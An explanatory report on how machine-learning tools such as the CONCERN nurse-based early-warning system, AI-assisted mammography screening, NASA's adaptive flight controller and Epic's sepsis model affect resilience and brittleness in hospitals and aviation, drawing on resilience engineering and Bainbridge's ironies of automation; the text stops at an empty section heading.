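# How machine-learning tools affect resilience and brittleness in high-consequence operations

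## What do resilience and brittleness mean in high-consequence work?

Resilience is an operation's ability to keep working, adapt and recover when events go beyond what its people and plans prepared for. Brittleness is a sudden, large loss of performance when conditions exceed what an operation, or a tool inside it, can handle. Both matter particularly to hospitals, airlines, air traffic services and armed forces because these organizations are handing parts of their work to machine-learning tools. The tools can spot trouble early, suggest actions and take over routine tasks. They can also fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions, when staff may be out of practice at doing the work without them.

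*Reliability Engineering for High-Consequence Systems* defines high-consequence work as work in which failure would be so severe that comparing the cost of prevention with the cost of failure almost always favours spending heavily on prevention. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight control, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and military command systems among the systems whose failure can cause such harm. Some of these fields were very safe before machine learning arrived. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A new tool in such a field can improve routine operations only slightly, but it can make rare situations much worse.

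A learning system, or machine-learning tool, is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, a common method, developers supply many past examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the software until its outputs closely match those answers. A hospital's early-warning model estimates from patient records how likely a patient is to deteriorate soon. Its developers fit it to the records of earlier patients, some of whom deteriorated. No programmer decides which mix of pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results counts as alarming, so a nurse has no written rule to check for where the model stops being reliable.

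A patient's safety depends on joint performance, meaning how well people and the tool do together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the figure stays at 20% and the tool has added nothing, although its own accuracy is still 70%. The 6% figure also holds only if the researcher keeps searching as hard as before and acts on every correct flag. The researcher's 80% is unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without the tool, and it may not stay at 80% after a few years with the assistant.

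### Planned and unplanned disturbances

People use "resilience" for several different things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted the technical uses into four. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprise. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, illustrates them for military readers with an electricity grid:

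- Rebound is a return to normal after a shock, as when repair crews quickly fix failed equipment.
- Robustness is the capacity to keep functioning through a disturbance that planners anticipated. Composite power poles that survive a storm provide it.
- Graceful extensibility is the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its limits. A backup generator does this during a blackout, though it suits long use poorly.
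- Sustained adaptability is the capacity to go on adapting as conditions change over the long run. Eisenberg's example is the microgrid, a small local grid that can support new functions.

These can conflict. A composite pole is more robust than a wooden one, but it costs more and is harder to replace once it breaks. The categories also overlap somewhat. For example, someone had to foresee a blackout to buy the generator, even if they had no idea what would cause it.

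In high-consequence work, the important distinction is between robustness and graceful extensibility. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods describes robustness as withstanding known risks, and extensibility as what keeps performance going "when we don't understand what the challenge is". Much of safety engineering aims for robustness. Engineers identify hazards, add safeguards, and assemble the evidence into a document called a safety case. The National Academies note that this works when the system runs in environments similar to the ones its designers considered. From here on, this report uses "resilience" to mean how well a system handles environments unlike those.

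Woods built the idea into a theory of graceful extensibility, set out in full in 2018. It starts from the premises that resources are finite and the world keeps changing, so any system can handle only a limited range of conditions and will eventually face something outside that range. His earlier overview, *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), describes how a brittle system can collapse at that boundary, while an extensible one can bring in new resources, relationships and priorities and carry on in a different way. For example, an emergency department facing mass casualties takes over more floor space, calls in staff and gets faster access to diagnostic units. If patients keep arriving, it uses up its own spare capacity and then depends on other parts of the hospital noticing and helping. Woods uses "saturation" for the point at which a unit has no capacity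 left to respond. This gives him a more workable definition of brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

Woods lists three ways a system can break down. Responses can lag behind a cascade of problems until capacity runs out. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals while making things harder for the others. An organisation can also hold on to an old approach while evidence against it accumulates. Woods contrasts two responses to the early weeks of COVID-19. Physicians set up informal networks and revised their views on when to ventilate patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals new guidance several times a day, and hospital systems struggled to keep up with it.

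Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, lists four abilities an organisation needs to perform this way in his slides *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (2020). It must respond to threats and opportunities, monitor what happens inside and outside, learn from both what goes well and what goes wrong, and anticipate longer-term changes in demands and resources. The mix depends on the job. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, suggests in its white paper *The Systemic Potentials Management* that responding and monitoring may matter most to a controller guiding aircraft through a sector, and learning and anticipating to those who plan traffic years ahead. It also judges that nearly all organisations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating. An early-warning model adds to monitoring, but the ward may not respond any better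 as a result.

Woods and Hollnagel define resilience somewhat differently. Hollnagel's definition has widened from recovering after a mishap to succeeding under varying conditions, and EUROCONTROL says resilience is no longer just the opposite of brittleness. This broad definition is useful to managers, but it includes routine work that goes smoothly. Woods's narrower definition makes it easier to ask whether a tool that improves routine work has made crises worse.

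*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) and *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) both rely on people for much of the adapting. Woods calls catching everyday breakdowns "a fundamentally human capability" and adds that people who do it well make their work nearly invisible. Managers then overestimate how sound the system is by design, and can cut the slack that was keeping it working. The 2026 paper looks to human operators for flexibility that does not reduce a system's reliability. But Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, point out that stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human judgement in a crisis.

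### Bainbridge's ironies

If people supply most of the flexibility, then automation's effect on them matters a good deal. The classic treatment is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and an operator stood by in case something went wrong.

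She begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable. This designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operators' two remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may become like an inexperienced operator again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone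 who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do so. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the task requires more skill than average.

Watching is no easier. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when they fail. Worse, the plant's owners ask the operator to check the decisions of a computer they installed because it makes those decisions better than the operator does. Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the trend is beyond control, so she advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

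Later writers have most often taken up Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. The psychologist James Reason, quoted in Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), likewise wrote that a control system that seldom fails denies operators the chance to practise the skills that justify their presence. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of the early 1980s relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which the next generation would not have. Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) applies her notion of irony, a solution that enlarges its own problem, to the wider field's reliance on training, procedures and design.

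Bainbridge's 1983 paper on process control is only a partial guide to learning systems. It argues from mechanisms and rests on a few small studies, some of which found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when workload is high. In another, pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. So the paper does not show that automation always weakens people. Many learning systems also only advise, which leaves the person with more of the task, though Bainbridge worried that an operator who follows advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Monitoring looks harder with learning systems than it was in 1983. Operators then could not check in real time whether the computer was following its rules, and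 a learning system may have no such rules to check. Separate studies have examined whether staff who work with learning systems lose skill.

### Why an average cannot show brittleness

Suppose two hypothetical operations do the same work. Operation A, which leans heavily on a well-tuned tool, handles 99% of ordinary cases correctly and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Operation B handles 97% of ordinary cases and 78% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of cases are unfamiliar, their overall success rates are:

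A: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605

B: 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.9605

A and B both succeed 96.05% of the time, so each fails about 40 times in a thousand cases. But about 30 of A's failures occur in the 50 unfamiliar cases, compared with about 11 of B's. A's success rate is 59 percentage points lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, while B's is 19 points lower. A is therefore far more brittle, which the overall success rate doesn't show.

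The tie also depends on 5% of cases being unfamiliar. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, A's success rate is 0.99 − 0.59*u* and B's is 0.97 − 0.19*u*, and these are equal only at *u* = 0.05.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 96.05% | 96.05% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 87.5% |

In a calm year with 1% unfamiliar cases, A has the better results, and a manager who compared annual figures would reasonably copy it. But unfamiliar cases tend to arrive together, because a new disease or enemy tactic changes many cases at once. In a week when every case is unfamiliar, A fails 60% of the time. An average over ordinary weeks can't show this, so any measure of brittleness has to score unfamiliar cases separately.

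Woods expects real organisations to drift towards A. In *Resilience is a Verb* he argues that as systems grow in scale and interdependence, average performance and the proportion of large collapses both rise. He draws on theoretical work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who showed in 2000 that systems optimised against expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones. This is a reason to look for the pattern in a hospital or an air force, but it does not establish that a given tool has produced it.

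Four terms describe the main ways a gap like A's can open. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a tool and the cases it now handles. More broadly, Sharma and Pursiainen write that designers typically build AI for uncertainty that past data can represent statistically, but a crisis may bring uncertainty of another kind. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with a tool.

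Several sources of brittleness can combine in a single case. Suppose a patient arrives with an illness that was absent from the early-warning model's training records, and the model returns a low risk score. The nurse, who has seen the model's scores prove right hundreds of times, moves on to the next bed. A doctor who examines the patient may not have assessed such a patient without a score for years.

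## How can a learning system help people recover from an unexpected event?

The early-warning model in that example missed the illness because its training records did not contain it. The nurse might still have felt uneasy, checked the patient's blood pressure again at 2 a.m. and typed a comment beside the reading. Some American hospitals now use a learning system that draws on such extra checks and comments to warn the whole team. Earlier warnings can help people recover from an unexpected event. A tool can also free up staff time for the emergency, and in an aircraft it can correct for damage before the pilot has worked out what broke.

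### Earlier notice

The hospital system is CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Older warning scores, such as the Modified and National Early Warning Scores, rate patients on abnormal vital signs, which often change late. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes one reason. A nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the blood-oxygen reading at normal, so the reading looks fine while the patient gets worse. Nurses tend to attach a comment to such a reading so that doctors will notice, and CONCERN uses that comment instead of the reading.

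The software produces its score in four steps:

1. It counts how often nurses recorded each vital sign, whether they did so at unusual hours, and whether they added comments, gave as-needed drugs or withheld scheduled ones.
2. It searches the nursing notes for topics such as an abnormal mental state or general concern.
3. A model fitted to 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019 combines these signals into an estimate of the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Deterioration here means death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team.
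4. The software converts the estimate into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where nurses and doctors can both see it, and updates it every hour.

Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, gives the example of a white blood cell count ordered at 2 a.m. An order at that hour is informative whatever the test result.

CONCERN's developers say that it predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score *x* appears in patients who will have an event *h* hours later with how often it appears in patients who won't:

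L(*x*, *h*) = P(*x* | event in *h* hours) / P(*x* | no event in *h* hours)

In past records, a red CONCERN score predicted an event 48 hours away about as well as a high score on the older scales predicted one 6 hours away. This 42-hour difference does not mean that doctors reached each patient 42 hours sooner, because nobody timed individual patients.

The best evidence that the warnings help is a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 and reported earlier in a preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals, so that staff on 37 saw the icon and staff on the other 37 worked as usual. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and excluded patients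 who were receiving palliative care or had do-not-resuscitate orders.

| First event in the hospital stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that at any given moment a patient's risk of dying was about 36% lower. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% versus 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint also reported 11.2% shorter stays, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later correction by the trial's investigators that puts the reduction at about 4%.

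The death figure may overstate the tool's benefit. The analysis followed each patient only to the first event, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. A tool that prompts more transfers will therefore remove some deaths from the count without preventing them. A rough check suggests that this doesn't explain the whole drop in deaths. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers, though the tool may also have changed which patients were transferred.

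A follow-up analysis on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page covers 1,013 stays with unplanned transfers from ordinary wards. Patients transferred from wards using CONCERN died less often than those from other wards. This is encouraging, but a ward that transfers patients earlier will send some who are less sick, which would lower the death rate among its transferred patients even if the tool saved nobody.

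The trial's one adverse signal was a 25% rise in transfers, but these transfers may be how the tool helps patients. Yin and colleagues point out that more transfers can reflect earlier recognition and appropriate care. The extra transfers still use beds, and a hospital whose intensive care unit is full may not be able to act on the tool's warning.

Other warning systems have done less well. At least one sepsis model already in clinical use was poor at telling sick patients from well ones. Even accurate warnings may not help. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of those without, so the alerts did identify patients at higher risk. But telling a nurse about the alert did not reduce deaths or transfers, perhaps because the nurses often already knew the patient was getting worse. CONCERN instead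 sends information from nurses to the doctors who can order treatment.

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital surveillance and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. The odds ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the models could have greatly reduced or greatly increased deaths. The estimate excludes CONCERN, which covered intensive care as well as ordinary wards. CONCERN's result is therefore good evidence for that particular system but much weaker evidence for early-warning models in general.

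Most of this evidence concerns expected emergencies. Hospitals know that some patients will develop sepsis or stop breathing, so they keep rapid response teams. But the developers trained the model on records from before COVID-19 and tested it during the pandemic, when hospitals were also short of staff. The main results pool all patients, so they don't measure how well the model handled the new disease. There is reason to expect it to cope better than a model built on vital signs and laboratory results, because a nurse can worry about a patient without knowing what the illness is.

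### What if nurses' judgement weakened?

This strength also makes CONCERN dependent on nurses' judgment. Rossetti and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that the nurse in these cases already knows the patient is at risk. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025), Rossetti says CONCERN "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs".

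Suppose a ward loses its experienced nurses, and their replacements don't recognise a slight change in a patient's colour or alertness. They take observations on schedule and write routine notes. The software counts an ordinary number of entries and shows green. A doctor who hears no concern from the nurse and sees a green icon may feel doubly reassured, although both signals come from the same nurse. The software adds nothing here, like the assistant in the previous section that misses whatever the researcher misses. A score based on vital signs would at least make different mistakes. Columbia University lists a 2026 study that found potential value in combining the two approaches.

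The signal could also weaken even if nurses' judgement stayed sound. During a surge of patients, a nurse may be too busy to chart, or may enter several hours of observations at the end of a shift. A green icon can then mean either that the nurse has no concerns or that the nurse has had no time to record them. Clinicians who tried a prototype raised the problem of late entries, though software can detect many of them. The trial is somewhat reassuring because patients did better with CONCERN even though staffing was poor from 2020 to 2022.

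New record-keeping software is another risk. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) examines tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. Clinicians who used early versions worried that notes could become formulaic and lose details such as a patient's mood or a doctor's uncertainty. If similar tools spread to nursing, the notes might no longer show what the nurse was worried about. CONCERN's developers intend to adapt the model as charting changes, but they would first have to notice the change.

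The most troubling possibility is a feedback loop in which a nurse who has come to trust the icon sees green and skips an extra check. The software would then have one fewer entry to count, so the icon could stay green and give the next nurse even less reason to look. This is conjecture. The trial ran for only a year at each site and did not measure how well nurses judged patients without the score. A hospital that adopts CONCERN should still check its nurses' ability to spot trouble, just as it checks its equipment.

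### Spare capacity

An early warning helps only if someone is free to respond. Peter Liu, who reviewed the CONCERN trial for the medical site JournalFeed, advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting an early-warning system. Learning systems may be able to supply some of the missing capacity by taking over routine work.

The clearest measurement comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software scored each examination for risk, sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to one radiologist.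 Screening 100 women therefore took roughly 90 + (10 × 2) = 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%.

That is very close to the trial's reported reduction of 44%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports the results for the trial's 105,934 participants. Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

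So the software saved work without making screening worse, and probably improved it. Whether it also made the clinics more resilient depends on what their managers did with the time saved. Take a hypothetical clinic that screens 450 women a week. Double reading requires 900 readings, and its staff can do 1,000, so the clinic is 90% busy. Software that cuts readings by 44% reduces the load to 504. The managers can keep all the staff, cut staff until the clinic is 90% busy again, or keep the staff and screen more women until it is.

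| Arrangement | Readings staff can do | Normal load | Spare | Shortfall if 20% more women come | Shortfall if the software stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 80 | – |
| Software, all staff kept | 1,000 | 504 | 496 | 0 | 0 |
| Software, staff cut | 560 | 504 | 56 | 45 | 340 |
| Software, more women screened | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 80 | 607 |

Only the clinic that keeps its staff and its old workload has become more resilient. It can absorb a surge, and if the software stops, it can return to double reading the same day. The clinic that cut staff handles a surge no better than before. Its shortfall in readings is smaller only because each woman now needs fewer, and the mammograms of 40 of the 540 women still go unread. It also has less spare capacity for other emergencies (56 readings a week, down from 100), and without the software it would be 340 readings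 short every week. It could keep up by having one radiologist read each mammogram unaided, but patients would lose the second opinion that double reading provides.

Screening more women is a good use of the saved time and may save more lives than idle capacity would, but time used this way is no longer spare capacity for handling unexpected events. Many clinics may have little choice about how they use it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes screening programmes that are short of radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. A clinic with unfilled posts would use much of the saved time to catch up.

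Margin is also hard to defend. In most weeks the 496 spare readings look like waste, and a manager who removes them will see costs fall and nothing go wrong. Woods warned that managers might cut this kind of slack. The spare time also has to be usable. Radiologists with a free afternoon can take on urgent scans from the emergency department only if they are on site, competent to read them and allowed to leave their own list. Similarly, the staff hours that a planning aid saves at a military headquarters won't be available for recovery if commanders respond by asking for more plans.

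The MASAI trial measured only routine screening for a familiar disease and included no planned surge or software outage. The case for resilience is therefore an inference from its workload figure. It is a strong inference because spare time is useful in any unexpected event. A doctor with two free hours can help during a flood, a cyberattack or an outbreak of a new disease, while an early-warning model helps only with patients who deteriorate.

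### Compensating for damage

A pilot whose aircraft's tail jams may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for extra staff to help much. In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test whether a neural network, a learning system made of many simple connected units, could make the correction itself.

A modern fighter's flight computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, the movable panels that steer the aircraft. When the pilot asks for the nose to rise at a certain rate, the computer uses a model of the undamaged aircraft to work out how far to move each surface. If a surface jams or breaks off, the aircraft no longer responds as the model predicts, so the computer's commands are wrong.

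An adaptive controller uses the error to correct itself. According to a NASA fact sheet, NASA engineers first planned a network that would map how the aircraft's aerodynamics had changed and pass the result to the controller. The version they flew in 2006 adjusted the controller directly. It compared the aircraft's response with the one the pilot had asked for and kept changing its commands to shrink the difference, without needing to identify what had broken.

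A simplified example shows the process. Suppose the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second, and damage has halved the effect of the controls, so the aircraft delivers only 5. The controller adds a correction *w* to the command, and the remaining error is

*e* = 10 − 0.5(10 + *w*)

At each step the controller increases *w* by *γe*, where *γ* (gamma) is the learning rate. With *γ* = 1, the error falls from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625, and soon the aircraft responds almost normally.

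A faster learning rate can help when the pilot has little time, but too high a rate stops the aircraft from settling. On the damaged aircraft, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5*γ*, where *γ* is the learning rate. At *γ* = 3 that factor is −0.5, so the aircraft overshoots back and forth before settling. At *γ* = 4 it is −1, and the aircraft keeps swinging forever. On an undamaged aircraft the factor is 1 − *γ*, so at *γ* = 3 it is −2 and the swings grow wider with each step. The designer has to choose a rate without knowing whether the aircraft will be damaged.

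The pilot complicates this further by correcting the same error. If the controller changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is adjusting to the previous one, each may overcorrect for the other. Engineers call it pilot-induced oscillation when a pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. A controller that works well in a computer simulation can therefore do badly with a human pilot.

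NASA's engineers had anticipated difficulties. *Problems Associated With the Use of a Dynamic Inversion Controller* (2005) recorded problems with combining an adaptive network and a dynamic inversion controller when control surfaces failed. In flight, the team simulated two main kinds of damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test in which the flight computer froze a stabilator, one of the movable horizontal tail surfaces. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers a second test, in which the computer abruptly made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

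With the network engaged, the destabilised aircraft regained some of its stability margin, which is how much further its behaviour could change before the pilot and computer lost control. But Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the network gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed, and that it was prone to pilot-induced oscillations. The lack of improvement was a serious disappointment, because a jammed surface is the standard example of what adaptive control is for. Their paper covers the follow-up work, in which NASA modified the network and compared several ways of adding adaptation to a controller.

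Of the three mechanisms, this one comes closest to handling a new kind of disturbance, because the network had no list of failures. The flight evidence is narrower, because engineers chose each failure in advance, produced it through software and planned the tests for a limited range of flight conditions.

Learning during the flight still matters. The National Academies describe racing drones whose controller had learned by trial and error before the race. The drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human pilots easily outflew them when the organisers changed the track slightly. NASA's network could keep adjusting after conditions changed, but it could not replace control force that the aircraft had lost. In the simplified example, the controller eventually has to command 20 degrees per second to get 10. If the surface reaches its limit at a command of 15, the aircraft delivers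 only 7.5 however long the network learns, and the pilot has to fly with that reduced response.

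## Why do learning systems fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions?

Training adjusts a tool to perform well on average over the cases in its data. It gives little assurance about cases unlike those, and the tool usually gives no warning when it encounters one. The racing drones that lost on an altered track were working properly, but their developers had trained them on the old track, so they flew in a way that suited it.

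### Average error

During training, an algorithm scores the tool's output on each example with a loss, a number that is larger for worse mistakes. It then changes the tool's internal settings, *θ*, to make the average loss over all *n* examples as small as possible:

*R*(*θ*) = [*L*₁(*θ*) + *L*₂(*θ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*θ*)] / *n*

Rare cases barely affect a tool's average error. If an emergency makes up one case in 100,000, getting every such case wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. Cutting the error on ordinary cases from 5% to 4.99% lowers the average by ten times as much, so training to minimise average error will favour that change even if it makes the tool useless in the emergency.

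Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, proved a general version of this for the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network, which has to keep working through natural disasters. As an event becomes less likely, its contribution to the average error shrinks towards zero in proportion, however the developer chooses to measure error. Training on average error therefore does nothing specific to prepare a system for extremely rare events. A developer can give emergencies extra weight, but an event half as likely needs twice the weight, and nobody can weight an event they haven't thought of. Artificial training examples have the same limit, because engineers can only create them for disasters they can imagine.

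The remaining option is online learning, in which the system keeps learning while in use. It has to try actions to find out which ones work, and some will fail. The paper's example is a network that tries out an unreliable mode of operation and cuts off disaster relief workers at a critical moment. NASA's adaptive controller also learned in use, but it could immediately compare the aircraft's response with the pilot's request. A hospital may not know for days whether a warning was right, and it can't experiment on patients to find out.

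The theorem doesn't depend on anything about radio, so it applies equally to an early-warning model that developers trained on average error. Matthiesen and colleagues say the result will hardly surprise practitioners, and they ran no experiments. They proved that training doesn't specifically prepare a tool for a very rare event, but not that the tool will fail in one. A new illness, for example, may look enough like old ones for the model to cope. The researchers also assume that recovering from a disruption takes very different actions from normal operation, and they analyse a system that must cope alone, whereas a ward has nurses and doctors.

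### Shifts and shortcuts

Routine changes can cause distribution shift, and it is hard to predict which ones will matter. The National Academies describe tools that lost accuracy when they received images from a different make of MRI scanner. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts deaths on general medical wards. At one hospital, the data shifted when staff changed how often they ordered two common blood tests. The model then became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the researchers found no shift.

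Many shifts in conditions degrade a model's performance gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on records from 2008–2010, on intensive care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case than before and raised seven more false alarms. Its performance had worsened materially but had not collapsed. Abrupt failure is more likely when conditions change suddenly, as in a pandemic, or when the training data contain no similar cases.

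The tool may give no warning in either case. Matthiesen and colleagues point out that engineers choose a system's inputs to describe normal conditions well. After a disruption, a very different situation can produce readings in the usual range. A fever and a fast pulse look the same on a chart whether the cause is a familiar bacterium or a new virus. The model scores them as it always has, and the result is a silent failure, a loss of accuracy that the tool does not signal and its users do not notice.

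Shortcut learning makes this worse. A tool learns a shortcut when it relies on a clue that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, treated antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the clue works well on old records but often arrives too late to help the doctor on a ward. It could also mislead in a hospital that routinely gives antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the problem, because those records reflect the same prescribing habits.

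### The sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

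At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. It caught just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and these were the patients its alerts were most likely to help.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well without detecting sepsis any earlier than the doctors did. Singh's team used a stricter definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

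Hospitals used the model even though it was poor at routine work, so this wasn't mainly a failure in unfamiliar conditions. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge accuracy across a population. A nurse who has had three false alarms in a shift can't tell whether 12% or 30% of alerts are right, and isn't told about the patients the model missed.

The model also transferred poorly to new sites. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version applied the same formula, with fixed coefficients, at every site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an area under the curve of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*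 cites results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

These figures are partly out of date because Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, setting each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

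| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, by site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, although most of its alerts were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get very different results. The second version performed worst at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres, whose patients tend to be more complicated. The results may slightly overstate its performance, because doctors could see its alerts, which may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

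In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### Alerts during COVID-19

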